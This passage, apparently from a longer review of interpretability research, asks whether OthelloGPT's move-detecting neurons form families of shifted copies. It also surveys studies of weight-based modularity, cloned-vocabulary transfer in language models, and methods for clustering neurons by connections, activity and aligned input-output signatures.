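The report's broadest evidence concerns the second half of the network. Lin and colleagues treated each MLP neuron as a yes-or-no detector that fires when its activation exceeds a threshold. They then tested which flanking patterns each neuron detects and scored it by F1. F1 combines precision (the share of the neuron's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases in which it fires), and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

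Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detected a set of patterns with an F1 above 0.99 over 60,000 board states. Each neuron fires when any pattern in its set is present. They counted only neurons whose patterns all make the same move legal, because some neurons are active on every move of every game and would otherwise count as perfect detectors of "any pattern at all". Each of these *pattern neurons* therefore has one target square, with an average of about ten neurons per playable square.

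The pattern neurons in layers 4 to 6 cover most of the 1,036 flanking patterns, 75.2% by a strict standard and 90.6% by a looser one (an F1 score above 0.9). The true figures may be higher, since only 960 of the patterns can ever make a move legal. If Lin and colleagues included the other 76 in the total, the neurons cover about 81% of those 960 by the strict standard and 98% by the looser one.

A haphazard collection of rules should leave more gaps than that, but any network that almost never predicts an illegal move needs full coverage, so the coverage doesn't show that the neurons are copies of one another. Which patterns each neuron combines would be better evidence. With 610 neurons for 960 patterns, many neurons must combine several patterns for their square. If the neurons form families, the same combinations should repeat across squares. For example, if one neuron handles the lines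 running right and down from B2, another should handle the same two directions from C3. Lin and colleagues show two examples of such combinations but report no comparison across squares.

They tested whether the neurons matter by ablating them and measuring the probability of the target move on boards where one of the neuron's patterns was present. Layers 0 to 2 had no significant number of pattern neurons. In layers 3 to 6, ablation lowered the probability of the target move by 1.5% on average and changed that of other moves by 0.03%. The effect is specific but small, perhaps because several patterns often make the same move legal and the neurons for the other patterns still fire. In layer 7, the last, ablating a pattern neuron instead raised the probability of its move by 15% on average.

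The neurons in layer 7 thus suppress the moves whose patterns they detect. Lin and colleagues suggest that this comes from training on random games, where the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Earlier layers presumably give some moves too much support, and the last layer reduces it. Whatever the reason, two neurons can respond to the same patterns and have opposite effects, so knowing what makes a neuron fire is not enough to tell whether it is a copy of another.

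Some of what the network has learned could not be the same for every square. Lin and colleagues found "clock neurons", such as neuron 18 in layer 0, which fire according to how many moves the players have made, whatever the moves were. They suspect that these neurons adjust the scores of squares by the stage of the game. A corner cannot be legal within the first five moves and rarely is for some time after. Lowering the scores of corners early on therefore helps a network, but the same adjustment would be wrong for a square next to the centre. Singh and colleagues later looked for rule neurons at each of the 60 playable squares. Their results were weaker at the 12 squares around the centre, which they took as a sign of more shared behaviour there.

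### Does the A4 rule have siblings?

According to the summary of the interim report, the rule of neuron L1N421 "does not generalize to translations across the board". This is the most direct statement in the literature that OthelloGPT's rules are tied to particular places on the board, but it can mean two different things.

It may mean that L1N421 does not do the same job for other columns, which is surely true. The neuron takes much of its input from the A4 token, and its output weights point at B4, C4 and D4. If it fired after a move to A5, it would affect the wrong squares. Any neuron whose output is tied to particular squares has this limitation, including every member of a perfect family of copies.

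The stronger meaning is that no other neuron applies the shifted rule. Such a neuron might, for instance, fire after a move to A5 when B5 and C5 are full, and push B5, C5 and D5 towards "yours". Only the absence of such a neuron would be evidence against the network having copies of the rule for different places on the board. Neither the interim report nor the note on L1N421 describes a search for one, so this stronger claim has no published test.

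*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* comes closest to a search for a full set of such neurons. It looked for neurons that respond when a move captures a given number of discs in a given direction, up to a given square. A neuron matched a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. In a given layer, most rules had either no matching neuron or a handful, while some had a great many. If the set were complete, every rule would have at least one. But the counts are for each layer separately, so a rule with no neuron in layer 1 may have one in layer 2, and a later ablation test did not confirm that the matched neurons flip the discs. These rules also depend on who owns the discs, while L1N421's rule does not, so the search could have missed neurons that apply L1N421's rule elsewhere on the board.

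The same project also describes L1N1411, a neuron that seems to fire when a new disc lands on F5, G6 or H7 and captures a diagonal line of discs ending at C2. It requires the line to end at a particular square but allows three moves, whereas L1N421 requires a particular move and ignores where the line ends. Two neurons are weak evidence, but these two do not look like copies of the same rule for different places on the board.

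A rule does not always work equally well when shifted, so anyone searching for shifted copies would have to choose carefully where to look. D4 is a centre square and never empty, so L1N421 needs to check only B4 and C4 to establish that the three squares below A4 are full. If the rule moves one column to the left, the third square becomes D3, which may well be empty. The same two checks would no longer establish that all three squares are full, and training might reasonably produce a different rule there. A missing copy at A3 would therefore be weak evidence that the network's rules are haphazard.

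A fairer test uses the game's symmetries. At the start, the two discs of each colour sit diagonally opposite each other, so turning the board by 180 degrees or reflecting it in either long diagonal leaves the game unchanged. These operations move A4 to H5, D1 and E8. Under random play, any pattern in the column below A4 is therefore as common as its rotated or reflected version on the lines leading inward from those three squares. If L1N421 had no counterparts even there, the case for unrelated local rules would be strong. Counterparts there but not at A3 would mean that the network had consistently learned what suits each place.

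The sample of games needs the same symmetry. Cao and colleagues found that a public collection of 990,623 random Othello games is lopsided because its compilers sorted the games and cut off the file at a size limit. One of the four possible opening moves starts only 10.78% of the games, rather than the 25% that symmetry requires. This imbalance can make averages differ between squares for reasons unrelated to the network.

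### What a general rule would cost

Even if a search found few siblings, OthelloGPT may not have missed a simpler solution. One reader replied that a general rule might not be any simpler, because the network must apply it all over the board at once. Another reader agreed, and thought it plausible that OthelloGPT is already close to the best that its design allows.

The 960 usable patterns are placements of 48 templates, an average of 20 each. Because a neuron gives only one number per move, a template that fits in 20 places needs about 20 neurons. Each neuron has its own 512 input weights and 512 output weights, even if they resemble another neuron's, so using similar rules in different places saves neither neurons nor weights. Tailoring a rule to its place can save a little, as when the rule for A4 skips the check on D4. This suggests that training would produce local rules that resemble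 each other where the board makes them equally useful and differ where it does not.

Suppose a network with tied weights keeps a separate vector for each square, already containing what lies along the eight lines from that square, and applies the same neurons to every vector. It needs only 48 detectors, but it runs each of them at all 60 playable squares. That makes 2,880 checks, three times as many as the 960 separate neurons perform, because the tied network also checks lines that run off the board. So the reply is right about the amount of calculation, and if anything understates the point. But the tied network has only a twentieth as many detectors to learn, and each one learns from examples all over the board, whereas a separate neuron for a corner square learns only from boards on which that corner matters.

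How much this advantage matters depends on whether examples and neurons are scarce. OthelloGPT had plenty of both. It trained on 20 million games, and Lin and colleagues worry that it is much too large for its task, which leaves it free to memorise heuristics that a smaller network would not have room for. Zhang's 6-by-6 network also has room for a separate neuron per pattern, since it has 512 neurons per layer and the same counting as for the full board gives only 316 usable patterns. So although many of its first-layer units concern particular squares, such as one that is active until a player moves to a given square, the effect of real scarcity remains untested.

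The efficiency argument also concerns finding legal moves on a known board, while L1N421 helps work out what the board is. For that task, the network may have too few steps. The obvious method is to replay the game move by move, which takes up to 60 sequential steps, but OthelloGPT has only eight layers. One commenter on the report said this is why the network learns heuristics, and guessed that a transformer shown the board directly, with one token per square, would learn an exact algorithm instead.

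## The case that sharing depends on how the network is wired

A third view holds that sharing depends more on how a network is wired than on the task. On this view, a network reuses a computation when the data for its different uses enter and leave through the same connections, and otherwise learns it again, even if the task is identical. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) reached this view in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* by analyzing small networks that do arithmetic. A transformer with one token per square would apply the same neurons to every square because its designer wired it that way. OthelloGPT has no such built-in sharing between squares.

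### Modules made of weights

Csordás and colleagues define a module as the subset of a network's weights that performs a particular function. They look for two properties. *Specialisation* means that the network uses different modules for very different functions. *Reuse* means that it uses the same module whenever it performs the same function. A network can have each property to a greater or lesser degree, and it can have one without the other.

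Csordás and colleagues define modules by weights because two functions can use the same neuron but different weights. Suppose a neuron fires when either the first or the third input slot holds a 7. The two signals reach it through different weights, which training has to set separately. Someone who recorded only activations would see one neuron doing the same job at both positions. In this sense, they write, units are mere "wires" that transmit information. A convolutional filter, by contrast, applies the same weights at every position.

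Activations can also make two computations look less separate than they are. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks, including responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In one type of network, most neurons contributed to both of these tasks. Removing the neurons most associated with one task damaged the other too, so the score for selective damage was 0. When Saha and colleagues instead removed directions in the activations, each of which combines many neurons, the score rose to between 0.37 and 0.47, so the two computations were partly separable even though they shared most neurons.

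To find a module, Csordás and colleagues first train a network on the whole task and freeze its weights. They then give each weight *w*ᵢ a logit *l*ᵢ, a number that sets the probability of keeping that weight:

P(keep *w*ᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*ᵢ)).

The probabilities start at 0.9. At each step of a second round of training, the procedure draws a 0 or 1 for every weight according to its probability, multiplies the weight by it, and runs the thinned network on one part of the task, such as only the addition problems. It then adjusts the logits to reduce

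error on that part + α × (sum of all *l*ᵢ).

The second term is a sparsity penalty, which pushes every logit down, so only weights that the subtask needs keep a high probability. The final binary mask keeps weights with a probability above one half and removes the rest, and the remaining weights form the module. The mask can't rescale weights, because rescaling might create a function that the network never learned. To set α, the researchers train a mask on the full task and raise α until performance starts to fall, then lower it slightly.

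Inverting the mask removes the module and keeps everything else. If a second subtask still works afterwards, it didn't depend on that module.

### Learning to add twice

In the double-addition experiment, a network receives four two-digit numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and must output *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each number has its own 20 input units, and each sum has its own 20 output units. The two additions are the same function on numbers from the same range, and differ only in which input and output units they use.

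Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network, which passes data through its layers once, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a state from each step to the next. They then trained a mask on *a* + *b* alone. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Network | Weights kept | Accuracy on *a* + *b* | Accuracy on *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Mask for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
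| Feedforward | All except that mask | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | Mask for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | All except that mask | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Mask for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | All except that mask | 4% | 96% |

The 1% scores are weaker evidence than the inverted masks. Computing *a* + *b* never requires the weights that bring in *c* and *d*, so the penalty would remove those weights even if both sums used one adder in the hidden layers. The inverted masks remove a complete working adder, and the network still computes the other sum almost as well.

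One control shows that the method can detect sharing. After training the feedforward network, Csordás and colleagues replaced one pair's input and output weights with the other's, so that the hidden layers processed both pairs in the same way. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost perfectly in the hidden layers. A single adder can therefore serve both pairs, but ordinary training did not produce one.

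Another of their tests complicates the result. When they inverted the mask only in the hidden layers and left the input and output layers whole, accuracy was around 90% on *both* sums, including the one whose adder they had removed. The network evidently contains spare adders, which the mask misses because it finds only one sufficient set of weights. Some spare adder might serve both pairs. The separation largely returned when they limited the input and output layers to the weights needed for the full task. Without the hidden weights for *a* + *b*, the LSTM scored 16% on that sum and 97% on the other. The split was less clean in the feedforward network, which scored 7% and 62%.

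The experiment also doesn't show whether the two adders work the same way. They compute the same function, but there are many ways to build an adder, and Csordás and colleagues did not compare the adders' internals.

### Different operations through the same slots

In a companion experiment with the reverse arrangement, the network received two numbers and a flag that set whether to add or multiply them, and both operations used the same input and output units. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped considerably in the first and last layers and less in the layers between.

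Removing the addition weights reduced multiplication accuracy to 69% in the feedforward network and 6% in the LSTM. Two different operations that used the same slots therefore depended more on shared weights than two identical operations that used separate slots. Much of the damage probably comes from the input and output layers, where the inverted mask removes weights that both operations need, as expected if sharing depends on wiring. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the location of the inputs and outputs affects sharing more than the similarity of the operations does.

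The two experiments differ in both the operations and the slots, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either. A third experiment, with different operations in separate slots, would help. Still, the two additions shared less than addition and multiplication did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if similarity between operations were the main cause of sharing.

Applying the same weights at every position does not guarantee reuse either. An LSTM does this, so it could learn one rule for "twice" and apply it to any command. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They then trained a mask to keep only the weights needed for a set of examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself while other commands appeared in combinations. The mask removed almost half of the output weights for the jump move, and the remaining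 network did badly on combinations with "jump". The mask would have kept a general rule for "twice", because the other commands needed it, so the network had instead learned some weights for particular combinations.

### Why routing is hard to learn

Csordás and colleagues suggest that the obstacle is routing, which means sending data to the right module and its results to the right place. For one adder to serve both pairs, the early layers must convert *c* and *d* into the same internal code as *a* and *b*, and the late layers must send each sum to its own outputs. A standard network has no separate mechanism for moving data. The weights that carry a signal also transform it, so two routes into the same module will usually deliver the data in different forms. Early in training, neither pair has a finished adder, and there is presumably little reason for the second code to match the first.

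If this account is right, reuse should become easy once someone supplies the routing, as it did when the researchers copied the input and output weights. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) provide another example in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*. They trained one network to compute *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*), and extracted the weights that mattered most for each. They then computed *a*(*a* + *b*) without retraining by feeding the output of the addition part, together with *a*, into the multiplication part. They had to connect the parts and put the intermediate result into the right format, but in networks trained with a strong sparsity penalty, this assembly was at least as accurate as the original network.

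*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect training itself to favor sharing. It studies networks in which gates open and close pathways for each example. The network must connect each of several groups of inputs to each of several groups of outputs, and it can use one common pathway or many private ones. Saxe and colleagues describe training as a race between these pathways, which the common one wins because every task trains it, so it learns faster. In their simulations, sharing dominated reliably once training covered about 40% of the input-output combinations, if the initial weights were small. The network could then handle combinations it had never seen.

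But Saxe and colleagues set the gates by hand, which removes the problem that Csordás and colleagues consider hardest. The race also favours sharing more strongly when each group of inputs connects to more groups of outputs. Double addition is the least favourable case, because each pair of numbers leads to only one output. A version in which a flag could send either sum to either output would show whether connecting each pair to both outputs is enough to produce a common adder.

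### Simultaneous use and spare capacity

A network cannot use one adder for two sums at the same moment, so it might have separate adders only because it needs to do both sums at once. To avoid this problem, Csordás and colleagues gave the feedforward network one pair at a time, with zeros in the other slots, and did the same in one version of the LSTM, but sharing remained low. Because OthelloGPT has to check every square in one pass, separate detectors for its squares would be only weak evidence for the wiring view.

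Spare capacity is a more serious limitation. For the task with addition and multiplication, the standard feedforward network had 2,000 units per layer, although hidden layers of 400, 400 and 200 units were enough. Csordás and colleagues note that networks too small for their task tend to share more. They saw this effect directly when they trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. A new first layer could undo each shuffle, so the rest of the network could be reused. But new tasks shared less than 20% of their weights with earlier ones until a layer filled up, after which sharing rose.

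In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) deliberately limited the capacity of networks. They designed a logical task whose 16 outputs all depend on two intermediate results, which in turn depend on three earlier ones. A network with hidden layers of three and two units can learn it. After ordinary training, larger networks used nearly all their units for the task. When they repeatedly removed the least important units and then the weakest connections, retraining each time, the larger networks came to resemble the small one.

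In this kind of reuse, several outputs read the same *result*, much as many of OthelloGPT's detectors read the same board. Using one adder in two places would instead reuse an *operation* on different inputs. Patil and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of reuse, and they say a network must relearn an operation to apply it to different inputs because data flow through the network along fixed routes. Pruning therefore shows that scarcity promotes shared results, but not whether it would have merged the two adders.

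### Two copies of English

Language models provide a test at a much larger scale. Researchers duplicate a model's vocabulary, so that every word has two unrelated tokens, and write some training texts in one set and the rest in the other. This creates two languages that are identical except for their symbols. As in double addition, the two have separate input and output weights but can share all the weights in between.

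In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) added invented facts to the training texts of such models. They measured how much training on a fact in one copy of English improved recall of it in the other, as a percentage of the benefit of training on it in the same copy. The result was −2.6% for a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% for one with 7 billion, effectively no transfer. The models learned word vectors with similar internal structure for the two copies, and a single linear transformation could largely align them, but matching words did not have matching vectors.

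Gaber and colleagues then tied part of each word's vector to its twin's. Tying 20% of the vector raised transfer to 8.6%, and tying half raised it to 82.7%. Transfer reached 78.6% when the twins started with identical vectors but could diverge during training. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, found a similar effect with up to eight copies. Separate tokens slowed learning, but models whose twin tokens started with identical vectors learned as fast as a model with only one copy. Training can use a shared solution when it starts near one, but it usually does not reach one from an ordinary random start.

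The clearest counterexample also comes from an experiment with cloned vocabularies. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) varied each copy's share of the training text. For each copy, they worked out how much text a single-language model would need to do equally well, and divided that by the amount of that copy's text the mixed model had seen. A value of 1 means that the other copies gave no net help. The last column shows the values expected if the copies shared everything, so that all the training text counted for each copy.

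| Training mix | Copy measured | Value found | Value with complete sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, 50% each | Either | 0.89 | 2 |
| Two copies, 90% and 10% | The rarer one | 2.08 | 10 |
| Ten copies, 10% each | Any | about 1.7 | 10 |
| Ten copies, one with 50% | A rarer one | 3.56 | 18 |

So some sharing arises without common tokens, when one copy dominates or when there are many copies. In the 90/10 mix, twin words also had more similar vectors than in the even mix. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that with ten copies, limited capacity forces the model to share its circuits. Wiring is not the only cause of sharing, although in every mix the benefit was far smaller than complete sharing would give.

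Evidence from real languages is harder to interpret because languages differ in more than their symbols. Between English and Arabic, Gaber and colleagues found 0.9% transfer, which rose to as much as 12.6% when they translated the text word by word into a common set of tokens. Most of the gap remained. Separate tokens may matter partly because they make it obvious which language a text is in. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) reports that models keep separate versions of facts when the language is easy to detect and informative about the data. Grammar may transfer better than facts. According to *What, Where, and How* (2026), earlier work found that multilingual models reuse the same circuits for grammatical processes their languages share.

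### Convolution-like copies without tied weights

Training can produce the same detector in two places even if separate wiring prevents one module from serving both. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, showed this in a fully connected network with 100 hidden neurons. The network was trained to classify random textures of 28 by 28 pixels by whether the pattern varied quickly or slowly across space.

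After training, about half the neurons responded only to a small patch of the image. Ingrosso and Goldt measured this concentration with the inverse participation ratio of a neuron's weights,

IPR = Σ*w*ᵢ⁴ / (Σ*w*ᵢ²)².

The ratio is 1 if a single pixel has all the weight and 1/784 if all 784 pixels have equal weight. During training, it rose for the local detectors and stayed low for the other neurons, which learned wave patterns across the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt compared the neurons using a measure that does not change when a pattern shifts, and the local detectors formed their own group. Their patches were spread over the whole image, so the group is a family of copies at different positions. In a one-dimensional version of the task, the detectors closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same data.

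Whether the copies appeared depended on the training data. Ingrosso and Goldt made a second set of images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges, and the network learned no local detectors from them. Pairwise correlations alone lead neurons to learn wave patterns, while edges involve relations among several pixels at once, which favour local detectors. The amount of data matters too. One of the networks with clear copies trained on 40 million images of 20 by 20 pixels. Ingrosso and Goldt also note that fully connected networks do not develop this structure in ordinary image classification unless researchers add something like pruning or a penalty. *Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) describes one such penalty, which encourages weights to take equal values. With it, a fully connected network trained on small photographs learned similar local patterns at different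 places in the image.

*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) calculates that, in a simplified case where the contents of different positions are uncorrelated, a network with tied weights learns exactly *P* times faster than one that learns a separate detector at each of *P* positions.

Ingrosso and Goldt's result may not carry over to Othello, because their images wrap around at the edges and an Othello board does not. The wrapping gives every position the same statistics, so the same detector is equally useful everywhere.

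## How neurons are clustered by input-output behaviour

Ingrosso and Goldt could recognise shifted copies because their neurons' weights sat directly on the pixels, so a copy showed up as the same patch in another part of the image. OthelloGPT's neurons read a stream of 512 numbers, none of which stands for a particular square, and there are 2,048 neurons in each layer. Nobody could find families among them by eye. Researchers who want to sort so many neurons use clustering, which puts items into groups according to a chosen measure of similarity. (Weight masks, by contrast, start from a subtask that the researcher already has in mind.)

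When clustering neurons to find copies, the similarity measure matters more than the clustering algorithm. Most existing measures find neurons that work together, but copies do the same job at different input positions and may never be active at the same time.

### Clustering by connections

One approach treats the network as a graph. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, makes each neuron a node and joins neurons in adjacent layers by an edge, whose weight is the absolute value of the connection between them. A good cluster has strong edges inside it and weak edges to everything else. Filan scores a division into *k* clusters X₁, …, X_k by its normalised cut:

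n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest of the network) / vol(Xᵢ).

W is the total weight of the edges that leave the cluster. To get vol(Xᵢ), one adds up the edge weights at each neuron in the cluster and sums over its neurons. Lower scores are better. The score also has a simple interpretation. Pick a cluster at random, then pick one of the edges attached to its neurons, with heavier edges proportionally more likely. The n-cut divided by *k* is the chance that this edge leads out of the cluster. (An edge inside the cluster counts twice, once for each end.)

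Finding the best division would take too long, so Filan uses an approximation called spectral clustering. It starts from the matrix *A* of edge weights and a diagonal matrix *D* that holds each neuron's total edge weight. It then forms the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A), and computes the *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors give each neuron *k* coordinates, which tend to be similar for strongly linked neurons. Finally, the k-means algorithm sorts the neurons into *k* groups with nearby coordinates.

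Any network with uneven weights will cluster a little, so Filan also shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered the shuffled networks. In one experiment, networks learned to compute 512 polynomials in two variables. After pruning, their average n-cut with 12 clusters was 8.0, compared with 9.3 for the shuffled versions. The trained networks clearly have some cluster structure, but an edge picked in the way just described still leads out of its cluster about two times in three (8.0/12 ≈ 0.67).

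Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, found even weaker separation using a different score, the share of a layer's squared weights that stays inside clusters. In a network trained to classify small photographs, dividing a layer into two clusters kept about 60% of the total inside them, compared with 50% for a random division. They tried clustering by weights and also by gradients, on the theory that weights that change together during training belong to the same circuit. Gradients worked a little better, but the clusters remained "highly enmeshed".

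They then trained networks with an added reward for keeping weights inside clusters. This produced smaller circuits. For a given image label, the ordinary network used 61% more parameters on average than the network trained to cluster. But the reward did not make the clusters more specialised. In the image classifier, some clusters were tied to particular labels, such as trucks, with or without the reward. In a language model trained on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialised by topic in either case.

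One of Filan's experiments comes close to the question about copies. The networks took two handwritten digits, compressed side by side into a single image 28 pixels wide, and had to output the last digit of their sum. Such a network has to recognise a digit on each side, so it may well contain two digit recognisers. In the control task, both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to classify it. Relative to shuffled versions of themselves, the networks that added were more clusterable than the controls, although their raw n-cuts were no better.

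This is what we would expect if the adding networks had two separate readers, but it doesn't show that the readers are alike. The n-cut measures how strongly two clusters are linked, not how similar they are. To test whether the readers are copies, we would have to shift the left-hand reader's input weights 14 pixels to the right and compare them with the right-hand reader's.

Patil and colleagues' *Neural Sculpting* has the same limitation. It analyses the connections that remain after pruning. Pruning makes the links between groups easier to see, but two adders with separate inputs and outputs would still look like two unrelated groups.

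### Clustering by activity and by effect

Neurons can also be treated as similar if they are active on the same inputs. Filan, Shlomi Hod and others linked neurons by the squared rank correlation of their activations over many images. They compared both activity-based and weight-based clusters with random groups of the same size from the same layer. They called a cluster *important* if removing it reduced the network's accuracy more than removing a random group did. One test of whether a cluster was *coherent* measured how strongly a single optimised image could excite all its neurons at once.

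More clusters were unusually important than chance would explain, and clusters were usually coherent by this test. But the typical cluster was not important in every network. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means as important as a random group, weight-based clusters averaged 1.21 in a large image classifier and only 0.68 in a medium-sized one. So a minority of clusters in the medium-sized network mattered a great deal, but many mattered less than random groups. Clusters showed almost no sign of specialising in particular image classes. Clustering by weights and by activity gave similar results overall, as did using 8, 12 or 16 clusters in the medium-sized network.

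Two neurons can be active on the same inputs without having the same effect. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, measured these two kinds of similarity separately in 249 small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They used "upstream" measures to test whether two neurons' activations vary together across inputs, or whether both are sensitive to the same pixels. They used "downstream" measures to test whether two neurons change the network's outputs in the same way, or whether the effect of one on the network's error depends on the activity of the other.

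For each measure, Lange and colleagues searched for the clusters with the highest modularity score,

Q = Σ_c (e_c − a_c²).

Here e_c is the share of all pairwise similarity that lies between neurons in cluster *c*, and a_c is e_c plus half the share that links *c* to other clusters. If similarity were spread at random, e_c would be about a_c², so Q measures how much more similarity falls within clusters than expected by chance.

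The two upstream measures usually produced similar clusters, as did the two downstream measures. But upstream and downstream clusters had little in common. This gap was slightly larger in untrained networks, so training is unlikely to have caused it. A clear example of the mismatch is OthelloGPT, where pattern neurons in the last layer suppress moves that earlier ones promote.

A description of what a neuron does needs to include both its inputs and its effects, with their signs. Lange and colleagues take the absolute value of each similarity, and Filan takes the absolute value of each weight. Either choice can make a neuron that raises a move's score look the same as one that lowers it.

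Lange and colleagues also expected dropout to make networks less modular, but it raised Q more than any other setting they tried. They attribute this to groups of neurons behaving like near-copies of each other, so that when training switches one off, another can supply similar information. These near-copies are backups that do the same job at the same position, unlike a family of copies, which does the same job at different positions. OthelloGPT was trained with dropout and has about ten pattern neurons for each playable square, so ordinary clustering might well find sets of backups without showing whether the same pattern recurs elsewhere.

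### Why copies land in different clusters

The OthelloGPT neuron L5N1393 shows the difficulty. According to Nanda, it responds mainly when C0 is empty, D1 holds an opposing disc and E2 holds one of the player's own. (The next few paragraphs follow Nanda in numbering columns from 0, so C0 is the leftmost square in the third row.) A disc played on C0 would flank the opposing disc along a diagonal running down and to the right, so C0 is a legal move. Suppose a copy of this neuron detects the same pattern one column to the right, on C1, D2 and E3, and raises the score of C1.

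Graph clustering groups neurons that have strong connections to the same partners. Two neurons that perform the same function at different positions read different squares and support different moves, so they need not share any partners. In a transformer, the raw weights are also a poor guide to these connections, because the 512 coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. Rotating the coordinates and adjusting the weights to match would change the absolute value of every weight but leave the network's computation essentially the same.

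Correlation fails because a board that contains one pattern usually doesn't contain the other, and some members of the family can never fire together. L5N1393 fires only if D1 has a disc, but the copy one step further down the diagonal fires only if D1 is empty. If two neurons each fire on 5% of boards, and never on the same one, their correlation is −0.05 / 0.95, or about −0.05. Squaring this gives a similarity of 0.003. A perfect family of copies would also fail Filan's test of coherence, since no single board can make all its members fire.

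These methods would be more likely to group L5N1393 with other neurons that deal with C0. Such a cluster could help explain how the network computes whether C0 is a legal move. But finding one such cluster for each of the sixty playable squares wouldn't show whether the network has sixty copies of one set of local rules or sixty unrelated sets.

### Describing neurons in terms of squares

The 192 probe directions let us describe a neuron's weights in terms of the board. The cosine similarities between its input weights and these directions form a table of 64 squares by 3 states that shows what makes the neuron fire. The same calculation on its output weights shows which squares its output carries information about, and comparing the output weights with those that produce the final move scores shows which moves it promotes or suppresses. Together, these tables form the neuron's input-output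 signature. Nanda used an input table of this kind to work out the function of L5N1393. Decision trees can provide a similar description from the neuron's activity.

The signature omits any information that the probes don't capture. Nanda found that the probe directions account for 64% of the input weights of L5N1393, and the table doesn't show what the other 36% responds to. The directions also overlap, so the same weight may count towards two squares. Fitting all 192 directions at once instead of one at a time would reduce this double counting.

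Comparing two neurons' signatures directly can miss that one is a copy of the other, so their tables must first be aligned by sliding one across the board. For example, an idealised input table for L5N1393 has a 1 for each of its three conditions and a 0 everywhere else. The table for its copy also has three 1s, but in different places, so the cosine similarity of the two tables is 0. Moving L5N1393's table one column to the right makes the two identical and raises their similarity to 1.

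In general, one would try all 225 shifts of up to seven rows and seven columns in either direction and keep the one with the highest similarity. The input and output tables have to move by the same amount, because a true copy that reads one column further right should also promote a move one column further right. Any standard clustering method can then use the aligned similarities.

The table compares L5N1393 with three hypothetical neurons, using idealised input tables for all of them.

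| Hypothetical neuron | Conditions | Similarity before shifting | Similarity after the best shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one column to the right | C1 empty, D2 opposing, E3 own | 0 | 1 |
| Same diagonal from C0, two opposing discs | C0 empty, D1 and E2 opposing, F3 own | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Row running right from C0 | C0 empty, C1 opposing, C2 own | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Alignment changes the copy from the least similar of the three to the most similar, and doesn't change the similarity of the other two.

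L5N1393's pattern can move up to two rows up or three rows down, and up to five columns to the right, so it has 6 × 6 = 36 placements in this direction. Four of these start on the centre squares, which are never empty, so a complete family would have members at the other 32. Repeating the comparison with the table in each of its eight orientations would also check for rotated and reflected copies.

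No published study appears to cluster the neurons of a game-playing network and then compare the clusters across squares. The methods in this section could be used to do this, but it is unknown whether OthelloGPT's neurons would form such clusters.

A partial version of the test needs no probes, because the game's symmetries (the 180-degree rotation and the two diagonal reflections) turn legal games into other legal games. One could run the network on many games and on the same games rotated 180 degrees, then look for a neuron whose activity on the rotated games matches L5N1393's activity on the originals. If L5N1393 has such a counterpart, it should detect F7 empty, E6 opposing and D5 own. This method would check at most three counterparts of each neuron, but it would cover all of the neuron's input, including the third that the probes miss.

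### Edges, mixed neurons and chance matches

Real copies won't match perfectly, partly because squares differ. The hypothetical copy of L5N1393 reads E3, a centre square that is never empty, so it only has to distinguish an own disc from an opposing one. It might have weights of 0.5 on "own" and −0.5 on "opposing", where L5N1393 has 1 and 0 for the corresponding square. With an adjusted bias, the copy would do exactly the same job, but the aligned similarity would be 0.91. A method that required nearly identical tables could miss it.

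The edges of the board can cause the opposite error, because some shifts push part of a table off the board. Ignoring the squares that fall off could give a perfect score to two neurons with only one condition in common. Counting those squares as mismatches is safer.

Neurons that detect more than one pattern are harder to cluster, and many of OthelloGPT's pattern neurons must do this. Suppose a neuron should fire when B2 is empty and either of two lines is complete: an opposing disc on B3 with an own disc on B4, or an opposing disc on C2 with an own disc on D2. No weighted sum of these conditions can do this without mistakes. The weights for B3 and B4 must together reach the neuron's threshold, and so must the weights for C2 and D2. The four weights then add up to at least twice the threshold, so either B3 with C2 or B4 with D2 must also reach it, even though neither pair completes a line.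 A neuron that detects both lines accurately therefore needs other input, perhaps the output of earlier neurons, which a signature made from board directions would leave out.

To separate a neuron's functions in an image classifier, *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) collects the image patches that excite the neuron most and groups them by the activity they cause in the previous layer. It then clusters these groups instead of whole neurons, so one neuron can belong to several clusters. For Othello, one could similarly collect the boards on which a neuron is most active, group them by which lines are flanked, and align each line separately. Two neurons could then match on a line they share even if their other lines differ.

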